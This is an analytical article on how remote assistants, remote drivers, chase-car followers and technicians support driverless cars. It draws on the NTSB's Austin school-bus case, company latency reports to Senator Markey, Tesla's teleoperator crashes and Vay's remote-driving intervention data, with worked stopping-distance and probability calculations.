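When police need a car moved at once, an officer may be able to do it fastest. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how an officer moved a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting in Austin. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, in communication with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car to a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. That is quick for a takeover by someone outside the company, but it depended on an officer being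 beside the car and willing to drive it.

### Choosing a path or drawing one

Companies have published almost nothing about which forms of instruction work best, so the evidence comes from universities. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to compare six methods, three for remote driving and three for remote assistance. In the assistance methods, the operator corrects what the vehicle perceives, chooses among suggested paths or sets waypoints.

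The experts watched recordings of five simulated scenes in which an ADS was stuck. It had detected an obstacle that was not there, could not find the lanes in unmapped roadworks, was waiting for a badly parked car at a junction, was behind a double-parked car on a road with a solid centre line, or could not find a gap for a left turn. The experts scored the methods without operating them, so the results are informed opinion.

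Correcting the vehicle's perception ranked first of the six for speed, mental demand and robustness to a poor network. It also ranked first, or tied for first, for the imaginary obstacle and the two parked cars, but last for the roadworks and the left turn. Half the experts thought it could not solve the turn at all. When a vehicle has detected the traffic correctly and still finds no gap, the operator has no obvious error to correct.

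Brecht and colleagues also asked how much risk each method would add if the operator made a mistake. They devised this measure because the usual ones, such as the number of collisions, describe the path a vehicle follows, which would be much the same whichever method produced it. Choosing a suggested path ranked safest, followed by waypoints and then correcting perception. Correcting perception also ranked last for controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge the danger and act against it. The experts said they gave the assistance methods low scores partly because an operator generally cannot change a decision after sending it.

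The recommendation was to combine methods. Operators would correct the vehicle's perception or choose its path when the problem is static and easy to see, and would drive remotely, with automatic collision avoidance, when traffic keeps changing.

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested some of these methods with 23 participants aged 18 to 28 who had no experience of remote operation. On a single monitor, participants looked down on a simulated three-lane road and guided automated vehicles through roadworks by choosing among suggested paths, clicking waypoints or drawing a line by dragging the mouse. Between one and four vehicles sent requests for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant tried every combination of method and number of vehicles once, handling 30 requests in total.

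The simulated ADS controlled speed and avoided collisions, but it did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres and had already planned the first 200. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a vehicle through by choosing paths, seven by setting waypoints and ten by drawing.

| Average result | Choosing a path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a line |
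|---|---|---|---|
| Workload on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Deviation from lane centre, summed along the route, in metres (lower is better) | 95.7 | 131.8 | 129.7 |

Participants also preferred choosing a path over the other two methods. They left the most requests unfinished when drawing a path, particularly with four vehicles. Across all methods, average workload rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 9.5 with four. The experts in the earlier workshop had ranked the three methods in the same order overall, although they assumed a vehicle following a drawn path would have no collision avoidance.

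The experiment favoured path choice because the suggestions always included at least one good path. A real vehicle may need help because its own plans are poor. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest waypoints as a backup. They also left out network delay, used only one type of scene and gave participants no quick way to cancel a path a vehicle had started to follow.

Colley and colleagues appear to be wrong that participants were most satisfied when handling two requests, a finding they use to narrow down the ideal number. Lower scores on their satisfaction scale are better, and the average was −0.86 with one request and −0.47 with two, so satisfaction fell. Misreading the scale would also explain why the abstract reports lower satisfaction with path choice, which had the best score. The experiment shows that people can handle two or three requests in quick succession, though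 their workload increases, but it doesn't establish that two is the best number.

Participants in ROADS knew they were looking at roadworks and only had to find a way through, whereas the agent in Austin had to decide what an ambiguous scene meant.

### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, investigation HWY26FH007), describes how a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then passed it. It gives no probable cause.

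At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. The street had two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central barrier. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo car had sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all,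 six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the other cars' passing prompted the question, but the NTSB gives the order of events without saying what prompted it.

The NTSB also does not explain the agent's answer. The agent may not have had a clear view of the lights, or may have inferred from the passing cars that the signals were off. The wording of the question could also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active, and the ADS cannot determine which from a one-word reply. Senator Markey's office suggested that network delay may have given the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stop arms were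 still out after the agent had replied.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, The Star reports. By January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

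The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street give that comparison some support. But the ADS did better than all of them by initially stopping, and it broke the law only after a person told it that the signals were not active. A software update that makes a car better at stopping for buses would not by itself prevent this kind of error.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that federal investigators later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

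### Why a wrong answer is hard to reject

Senator Markey's office argued that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances vary in strength. Zoox says in its letter that even if an operator's picture is outdated, its taxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Nuro, which makes driving software, says that its ADS overrides inputs that could create a risk. Waymo says that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but it says only that the ADS "can" reject advice in general. Tesla describes limits on remote commands, such as a maximum speed and a connection check.

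These claims are most credible for paths, because a vehicle can detect a cyclist in its way without the operator's help. The same reasoning applies to Zoox's example of outdated information, since the vehicle's sensor data is more recent than what the operator sees.

The answer about the school bus was harder to check. An obstacle check might not have ruled out driving on, since the bus was on the other side of the street and the lane ahead may well have been clear. The danger was that a child might step out too late for the car to brake, which is why the law requires everyone to wait. To reject the answer, the ADS would have had to establish that the signals were active, which was the question it had sent to the agent.

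A calculation with invented numbers makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and expects its agents to be wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The agent says "No". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active is now

(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. The answer has done what the designers wanted and settled the question, but in this case it was wrong. If the software had started at 99%, the same "No" would have left the probability at about 84%, and the car could sensibly have refused to move. But software that is 99% sure has little reason to ask.

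Waymo says that its ADS sometimes asks for advice as a precaution, even when it could proceed confidently without it. In those cases the vehicle can reject the reply, because it already has a firm estimate of its own. Nobody outside the investigation knows how confident the car in Austin was when it sent its question. If it was nearly certain that the signals were active, it should not have accepted the answer, and the fault lies partly in how the software weighs human advice.

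A vehicle can also treat some answers more cautiously than others without knowing which are wrong. Waiting unnecessarily for a bus wastes a minute or so, while passing one illegally could kill a child. A designer could therefore require the probability that the bus's signals are active to fall below 1% before the car moves. In the example above, one "No" would not be enough, but a second agent's "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4% if the two agents make mistakes independently. If both see the same video of a bus with its lights washed out by the sun, the second answer would reduce it much less.

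Splitting the question into two parts would also help. So would asking the agent to mark the stop arms on the picture, because the ADS could then compare those marks with its own detections. All these measures slow replies and take more of the agents' time. After an error, Waymo's published response is to revoke the agent's certification immediately and require retraining before the agent returns to live work.

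## Driving the vehicle from a distance

The ADS can reject a bad answer from a remote assistant, but the vehicle will carry out a remote driver's mistake unless it has a separate safeguard. Six of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey say that their remote staff do not drive. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, and Vay, a car-sharing company with a service in Las Vegas, relies on remote driving.

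### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is stuck at the end of a dead-end street. The steps below mostly follow the rules in Tesla's letter to the senator.

1. The car stops. Tesla requires a remote driver to start from a stationary car, though elsewhere in the same letter it sets the limit at 2 mph or less.
2. The ADS or an employee in the car asks for help. The operator must first try everything short of driving, such as setting a new waypoint or sending a "nudge", a command that moves the car a short distance at low speed.
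3. The system checks the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle before it accepts any command. The operator also has to work out what surrounds the car, which no automatic check can confirm.
4. The ADS grants control, and the operator becomes a remote driver.
5. The remote driver moves the car. Tesla limits its acceleration and caps its speed at 10 mph. Some systems also correct inputs that would cause a collision.
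6. The remote driver brings the car to a place where the ADS can cope, and returns control to it.

Tesla does not describe the last step, but a rescue is little use without it. The car must also be able to stop by itself if the link fails while a person is driving it remotely.

### How delay lengthens a stop

If something blocks the road, the distance a remotely driven vehicle needs to stop is

distance = speed × (delay both ways + reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

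The stopping distance has two parts. The first is the distance the vehicle covers before it starts to slow, while the picture travels to the control room, the driver reacts and the command travels back. The second is the distance it covers while braking. The figures in the table are illustrative and based on an assumed delay of 0.15 seconds each way, a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

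| Speed | Covered during the delay | Covered during the reaction | Covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 2.0 m | 7.8 m |
| 20 mph | 2.7 m | 8.9 m | 8.0 m | 19.6 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 18.0 m | 35.4 m |

A driver in the car who reacted equally fast would stop in 31.4 metres from 30 mph, so the delay adds 4 metres. Reaction time matters more, because one second is optimistic for someone who has just taken over in an unfamiliar scene, and each further second adds 13.4 metres at that speed.

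The network also causes only part of the delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) splits the delay into the time from the camera to the driver's screen and the time from the driver's command to the movement of the vehicle's controls. In a road test over a 5G network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the car could take up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, mostly because of the steering system, not the network. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). At that speed, the car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds.

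### The delays that companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The figures below come from their letters and from later correspondence that his office published.

| Company | Delay reported | What its remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms from vehicle to control room; 500 ms at worst | Advise |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms one way to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad | Advise; a 2 mph forward prompt |
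| Nuro | 200 ms one way | Advise |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Advise |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Advise |
| Aurora | None | Advise |
| Tesla | None | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph |

Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets people drive remotely, gave no figure, so all the published figures come from companies whose staff give advice. For an assistant, a delay of a third of a second is a small part of an exchange that takes several seconds. The senator's office notes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make advice dangerous.

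The figures are also hard to compare. Waymo's is a median, so half of its transmissions take longer, and the company does not say whether the figure includes the time to process and display the video. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds for a full loop. If May Mobility's worst case applied in both directions, the loop would take one second, and a remote driver at 30 mph would need about 45 metres to stop under the assumptions above. May Mobility's staff cannot drive its vehicles remotely, but the example shows why an average delay is not enough to judge a remote-driving system.

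Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether distance affects delay. Waymo says that its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart, because the route through the network matters more than geography. The senator's office replies that Waymo's agents abroad have a delay two-thirds longer than those at home. Both claims fit the data, because a thousand miles within a good network may add very little delay, while a link across the Pacific adds a tenth of a second.

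### The 300-millisecond threshold

The senator's office also warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 simulation study by Neumeier and colleagues. Newer experiments showed problems at similar or shorter delays, but none involved people driving cars in traffic.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a mobile robot with different delays. They first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, their accuracy kept falling, but they did not slow down significantly further. People seem to compensate for delay by slowing down, up to a point. The degrees of freedom in the statistics imply only about ten participants, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

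*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found a sharper limit in 180 simulated drives. Lane keeping was reliable with video delays below 150 milliseconds, but the share of completed drives collapsed between 150 and 225. Adding a delay to the commands made the car unstable sooner. However, the driver was an automatic lane-keeping controller. A person can see a bend coming and slow down, so the result doesn't show when a human would leave the lane.

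The simulated delay was also constant, which makes remote driving easier. According to earlier work summarised in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), remote drivers cope better with a short, steady delay than with one that varies a lot. Drivers can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the car always responds a fifth of a second late, but not if the delay keeps changing. Delay on mobile networks varies most when the vehicle is moving.

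A threshold of 300 milliseconds is therefore too simple. It doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the video alone or to the full loop, and performance can start to suffer at shorter delays. Speed matters just as much, because in 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. The same network might be adequate for leaving a car park but dangerous on a main road.

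### How fast a remote driver may go

Tesla and Waymo both have a way for remote staff to move a stuck car, at up to 10 mph for Tesla and 2 mph for Waymo. A Tesla operator who has taken control can steer freely, while Waymo's staff can only prompt the car to move forward at fixed steering angles to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo says the prompt has not yet been used outside training.

Under the assumptions in the stopping illustration, a car needs about 1.2 metres to stop at 2 mph, against 7.8 metres at 10 mph. If it hits something at 2 mph, it also does so with one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at 10 mph. The drawback is that Waymo's tool solves only one problem. It would be little help to a car that had to turn round in a dead end, and Waymo would probably have to send somebody to fetch the car. Tesla says its wider permission is meant to avoid that wait.

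### Tesla's three reported crashes

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential until May 2026. The descriptions showed that a remote employee was driving in two crashes in Austin, and a later filing added a third such crash, in Houston. O'Kane (2026) reported in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* that both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

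In July 2025 a Tesla stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The safety monitor had minor injuries but was not admitted to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. In January 2026 another safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Tesla reported no injuries.

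The Houston crash happened in May 2026. According to the description in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and was getting remote support to leave when it entered a grassy slope. The operator continued and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. The description does not identify who asked for help. This was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver type as remote, so a search of that field alone would have missed both Austin crashes.

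All three cars were going slower than 10 mph. A speed cap makes a crash less severe, but it does not stop a remote driver from steering into a fence. The descriptions give no cause, but delay does not seem to be the main one, because the obstacles were stationary and a car at 8 mph travels only about 1.1 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. The remote drivers may have misjudged the car's position or not seen the obstacle. It is also unclear why the safety monitors in Austin did not brake in time. A monitor who has just asked a remote driver for help may well expect that driver to handle the situation.

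Electrek compares the Houston crash with Waymo's 2 mph tool, which it considers a match for "almost exactly the Houston scenario". The speeds match, but Waymo's tool moves a car sideways out of fast traffic, while the Tesla operator was trying to find a way out of a side street.

These three crashes do not give a crash rate, because Tesla does not publish the number of remote drives. One rescue in ten would end in a collision if there were 30 drives, but only one in 10,000 if there were 30,000. Crash reports leave out successful rescues, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't help establish the rate. The number of drives can't be estimated from the size of the fleet either, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often each car gets stuck.

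Even if the number of drives were known, the crash rate would be quite uncertain, because with only three events, the expected number of crashes over the same period could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. A fair comparison would also require data on how often drivers inside the vehicle hit things in the same awkward places.

### What Vay learned from 183 interventions

The best evidence on remote driving in real traffic comes from Vay. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainee remote drivers who drove 14,292 km in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, which supported the research. The drivers sat in front of three screens with a steering wheel and pedals, and heard traffic noise through headphones. They drove in daylight,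 on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and never in rain, snow or ice. A safety driver in the car could take over at any time.

Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a remote driver's error, about once every 78 km. The count excludes interventions caused by technical faults or other people's bad driving, so it measures the remote drivers' performance and not the whole system's. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) breaks down the same interventions by cause.

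| Error by the remote driver | Share | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted too late to other road users or obstacles | 37.7% | Two-thirds at junctions; 61% below 6 mph |
| Began to leave the lane | 22.4% | 78% to the left; 44% below 6 mph |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% | 77% by drivers with under 200 km of experience |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 7.7% | 64% above 19 mph |
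| Other | 13.1% | |

Driving slowly did not prevent the most common errors. Drivers tend to go slowly at junctions and tight turns, where they have to watch several directions and position the car accurately. This is a problem for companies that rely on a low speed limit, because cars often get stuck in these places.

The late braking is more surprising, because in 25 of the 27 cases involving the least experienced drivers, the driver had seen the sign or light and said so aloud, but then did not brake enough. Vay's drivers could not feel the brakes, so they had to judge the deceleration from the picture and a display. In a survey of 19 Vay drivers, 11 called braking a challenge. One with 1,000 to 1,500 km of experience described releasing the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary.

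Most of the errors were minor. Hans and Adamy placed 104 cases in a category that covers failing to stop at a stop sign and making other road users react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and in one of those the potential damage was minor. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the errors would have led to danger if the safety driver had waited.

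They also looked for harsh driving in a separate set of 2,644 km, which included trips with nobody in the car. They counted braking as harsh above 2.5 metres per second squared, half the deceleration used in the stopping illustration, and found 558 such events. Drivers who braked late for a stop sign or red light had been going faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases.

### How much practice a remote driver needs

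Interventions fell steeply over a driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Beginners with under 200 km of experience braked too late for a sign, at 6 mph or more, about once every 165 km, while more experienced drivers did so once every 1,270 km. The gap was wider for leaving the lane in a slow turn, which beginners did once every 197 km and more experienced drivers once every 5,080 km, but the second figure is based on only two cases.

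Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found that Vay's remote drivers stopped getting faster after about 400 km of experience, at an average of 13 to 16 mph, while their control of the car improved up to 600 km. Drivers also did better when their training covered the streets of the service area in detail.

Some of the fall in interventions may come from a change in who was driving. All 25 drivers contributed data below 200 km, but only 18 contributed to the next stage and 16 to the last. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything. Safety drivers may also have become more patient with colleagues they knew. I doubt this explains the whole effect, since the drop is large and the drivers were also going faster, but comparing the same 16 people throughout would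 have been more convincing.

The learning curve is a problem for a driverless fleet. Vay's drivers practise all day because driving is their job. A remote driver who only rescues stuck cars and moves each one 50 metres would need 8,000 rescues to cover 400 km. They could remain a beginner for an entire career unless the company provides a lot of practice in a simulator or on quiet roads. Tesla says its operators get extensive classroom and behind-the-wheel training and rehearse real cases in simulation, but it does not say how far they drive in training.

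### When driving is better than advice

A company could avoid all of this by letting remote operators only advise the vehicle. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) argue that too many companies choose advice because it is easier to build, when they should first look at what their vehicles cannot do alone. Their worked example is a driverless lorry that travels mostly on motorways between two depots.

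They favour remote driving where the difficulty lasts for some distance, such as several miles of road without lane markings, or where the usual rules no longer apply because of roadworks or a crash. A remote assistant can help the ADS past a local problem but cannot make up for a skill the ADS lacks. They favour advice for changing a route because of bad weather, and at weigh stations and toll booths, where the task is mainly to understand what the staff want. Advice also works better where the mobile signal is weak. They recommend neither for sudden conflicts with other traffic, because a remote person seldom has time to help.

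Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, and the paper's argument covers one kind of lorry and includes no measurements. Hans and Walter also go too far in assuming that a vehicle must stop before an assistant can help it, which would make advice slow and disruptive on a motorway. Motional says its agents usually help vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly, so a full stop is not always necessary.

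Their conclusion about roadworks still agrees with that of the experts in Brecht and colleagues' workshop, who preferred remote driving when traffic keeps changing. At a busy junction, a remote driver can do more than an assistant but can also cause more harm, and the most common error among trainees in Vay's data was reacting too late to other road users.

The strongest argument for remote driving is that a person could take over before the lorry reaches a difficult stretch, without stopping it in traffic. This argument also has the least evidence behind it. Tesla does not allow a takeover above 2 mph, and Hans and Walter themselves list the safety of a moving takeover as a question for future research.

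## The person who follows the vehicle or goes to it

A remote driver can move a stuck car only while the connection works, and nobody in a control room can wake a sleeping passenger or push a broken-down car out of a junction. Somebody has to be at the vehicle to do these jobs. That person may ride in it, follow it or travel to it once it has stopped.

### In the car, behind it or on call

A safety monitor inside the vehicle is closest to the controls, sees the road ahead, feels the car brake and can talk to the passengers. Having a monitor on board doesn't always prevent a crash, since both Austin cars that crashed while Tesla's remote drivers were controlling them had one in the driver's seat.

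An on-site follower sees the vehicle from outside and may notice an open door, a wheel over the lane line or a cyclist coming up beside the vehicle. Unless the follower has a stop control to halt the vehicle, they can only watch until it stops, then park, walk over and get in.

California's rules address the role of incident technician. The technician cannot see the incident before arriving and relies on information from the control room. The technician cannot prevent a crash but can deal with its aftermath, and does not have to spend the day following a car that is working properly.

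| | Safety monitor | On-site follower | Incident technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before trouble starts | Inside the vehicle | A few seconds behind it | At a depot or elsewhere in the service area |
| Sees | The road ahead and the cabin | The back of the vehicle and the street around it | Only what the control room reports, until arrival |
| Can do while the vehicle moves | Brake and steer | Order a stop, if the company provides a control | Nothing |
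| Can do after it stops | Drive away at once | Walk over and drive it, if it has manual controls | The same, after travelling to the scene |
| Staff needed | One per vehicle | One or two per vehicle, with a second car | One for many vehicles |

### The black Teslas in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard (The Texas Tribune, 2026). On 22 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that drives had just started "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, added that "a few" vehicles would be unsupervised at first and that their share would grow (*Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, Claims Journal, 2026).

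Joe Tegtmeyer, a robotaxi user, posted a video the same day showing two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, according to Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’*. In the video, he calls the car behind a "chase car" and says he thinks Tesla is using it for validation. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was doing. About a week after the launch, neither Musk nor Tesla had publicly explained the cars following the robotaxis, according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*.

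Electrek nevertheless wrote that the trailing cars "undoubtedly" carried safety monitors ready to intervene. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) repeated the claim the next day, but it relied on Electrek and the same video, so it is not independent evidence.

The inference is reasonable, because a company that has just taken its employees out of the cars has an obvious reason to keep some of them nearby. But the video doesn't establish who was in the black cars or whether they could stop a robotaxi. The footage would look the same if they were there to record how the robotaxi drove or to retrieve it if it got stuck. Musk's own wording was accurate either way, but Tesla's official account called the rides "full unsupervised", which would be misleading if the followers had a stop control and much easier to defend if they only collected data.

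Later reports tracked how many Tesla robotaxis ran without a safety driver or monitor aboard. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about a dozen were fully driverless and most still had a safety driver. By August, crowdsourced data on 170 Austin rides over two weeks, in 54 vehicles, showed no monitor aboard any of them, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* attributed part of the apparent increase to better tracking. Outsiders depend on such trackers because Tesla does not publish fleet data. In September The Texas Tribune, citing the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker, put the number of unsupervised Teslas at more than 200 across Texas and Florida.

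An empty driver's seat doesn't show whether another car is following, so these counts can't settle whether Tesla still uses followers. It is unlikely that every robotaxi has one, because passengers would probably notice more than 200 extra Teslas following closely. Tesla could still be using them when it enters a new city or tests new software, and it does not appear to have confirmed or denied this.

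### What a follower can stop in time

Before Tesla had people follow its vehicles, Nuro sent staffed cars behind some of its small driverless delivery vehicles, and companies testing delivery robots on pavements have often had an attendant walk behind each one. Following works well at walking pace. A robot moving at 4 mph travels less than 3 metres in 1.5 seconds, and the attendant can catch up with it and hold it.

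A car on a main road is much harder to supervise from behind. Suppose a follower keeps a two-second gap behind a robotaxi travelling at 30 mph, which is 27 metres, and the robotaxi fails to slow for a queue of stationary traffic. If the follower takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press a stop control, the robotaxi covers 20 metres before it begins to brake. The table gives the same calculation at three speeds, assuming braking at 5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier illustration of remote driving, and no delay on the radio link. The last column adds the gap, the robotaxi's stopping distance and 5 metres for the robotaxi's length.

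| Speed | Gap to the follower | Covered before braking | Covered while braking | Distance from follower to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9 m | 7 m | 2 m | 23 m |
| 20 mph | 18 m | 13 m | 8 m | 44 m |
| 30 mph | 27 m | 20 m | 18 m | 70 m |

A safety monitor who also took 1.5 seconds to react would need the same 38 metres to stop the car from 30 mph, but the follower has a worse view. To stop the robotaxi just short of the queue, the follower has to recognise the danger from 70 metres away, with a car in the way. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb directly in front of the robotaxi may be hidden from the follower until it is too late to stop.

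The follower must also decide that the robotaxi isn't going to brake by itself, and the clearest sign is that its brake lights have not come on. At 30 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, has to start 36 metres before its stopping point. A follower who waits until the robotaxi has passed the 36-metre mark is too late, because the stop control needs 38 metres. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared would reduce this to 31 metres and leave almost 5 to spare, but only if the follower began to react the moment the brake lights should have come on. Followers could press the button earlier, but this would cause many unnecessary stops in traffic.

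Those stops endanger the follower too. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared without warning, and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5, the entire 27-metre gap disappears. Following more closely increases this danger and blocks more of the view. Dropping back improves the view of the street, but other cars can pull into the gap, and the follower is more likely to be separated from the robotaxi at a red light.

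A stop control in a chase car has much the same use as a remote monitor's stop order. Both help with problems that develop slowly, such as a car drifting towards the wrong side of the road. The follower, who has a direct view of the street, should notice these problems sooner than the remote monitor.

### A second person in the chase car

Somebody also has to drive the chase car, and a driver who is checking a mirror or looking for a gap at a junction is not watching the robotaxi. An Electrek reader raised this problem in a comment, and argued that a lone person in the chase car might have to supervise two cars at once. If both cars ran the same self-driving software a few metres apart, they could make the same mistake at the same moment. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the chase cars were driving themselves, but relying on one person to supervise both cars would be a real weakness, because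 that person would have to rescue their own car first.

With two people, one drives and the other watches with a finger on the stop control. This solves the problem of divided attention and lets the driver concentrate on keeping a safe gap. The watcher still sits in the same place with the same obstructed view, so the distances in the table don't change much. The watcher also has to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happens, which people did badly in the vigilance research.

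A live forward video feed from the robotaxi would improve the watcher's view more than another observer would. The watcher would see the road ahead of the robotaxi as well as the street around it, but would have to divide attention between the screen and the windscreen. A second person in the robotaxi's front seat would need no video, but the company could no longer claim to be testing an empty car.

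### What presence adds after a stop

The follower's limits matter much less once the vehicle has stopped. At the shooting in Austin, a Waymo car trying to make a U-turn ended up sideways across the road, blocking an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo, as the company's training guide for emergency responders instructs, and then got in. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), the ambulance looked for another route. The city's emergency medical service said the officer had moved the car quickly enough for its units to proceed, and that the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

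A follower who already had the right access could have walked to the car, and no officer would have had to leave the response to a shooting. But the follower would also have brought a second car into a street that was already blocked. A technician would not have brought one until called, but would probably have arrived well after the officer had finished.

Passengers sometimes need a person on site too. OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026) reports nearly 100 emergency welfare checks in Austin after robotaxi passengers fell asleep or stopped responding. It is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it should be treated with some caution. A remote agent can speak through the car's audio link, but if the passenger doesn't answer, the agent can't tell whether they are sleeping heavily or have had a stroke. An employee beside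 the car could open the door, try to wake the passenger, and call an ambulance only if that failed. Most of these checks probably did not need an emergency crew, though the summary does not include their outcomes.

Police also have to know what to do with the vehicle. Officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told PERF, a police research organisation, that driverless cars struggle with irregular street closures and do not always respond properly to an officer directing traffic. They also said that vehicles and procedures differ between companies. An officer who has learned to disengage one company's ADS may not know how to disengage another's. A follower or technician can talk to police at the scene, explain where the car was going and move it without a training guide.

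Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer could not drive it away as the officer in Austin did. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla opened public rides in Dallas on 19 November 2026, making it the second city to get the vehicle after Austin. In *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way*, Chemello (2026) asks how emergency workers would override such a vehicle. The company could have remote staff move it, which requires a working network. It could also send a technician with a handheld controller or a tow truck, but either would have to get through whatever traffic the car has caused.

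### Police officers as roadside staff

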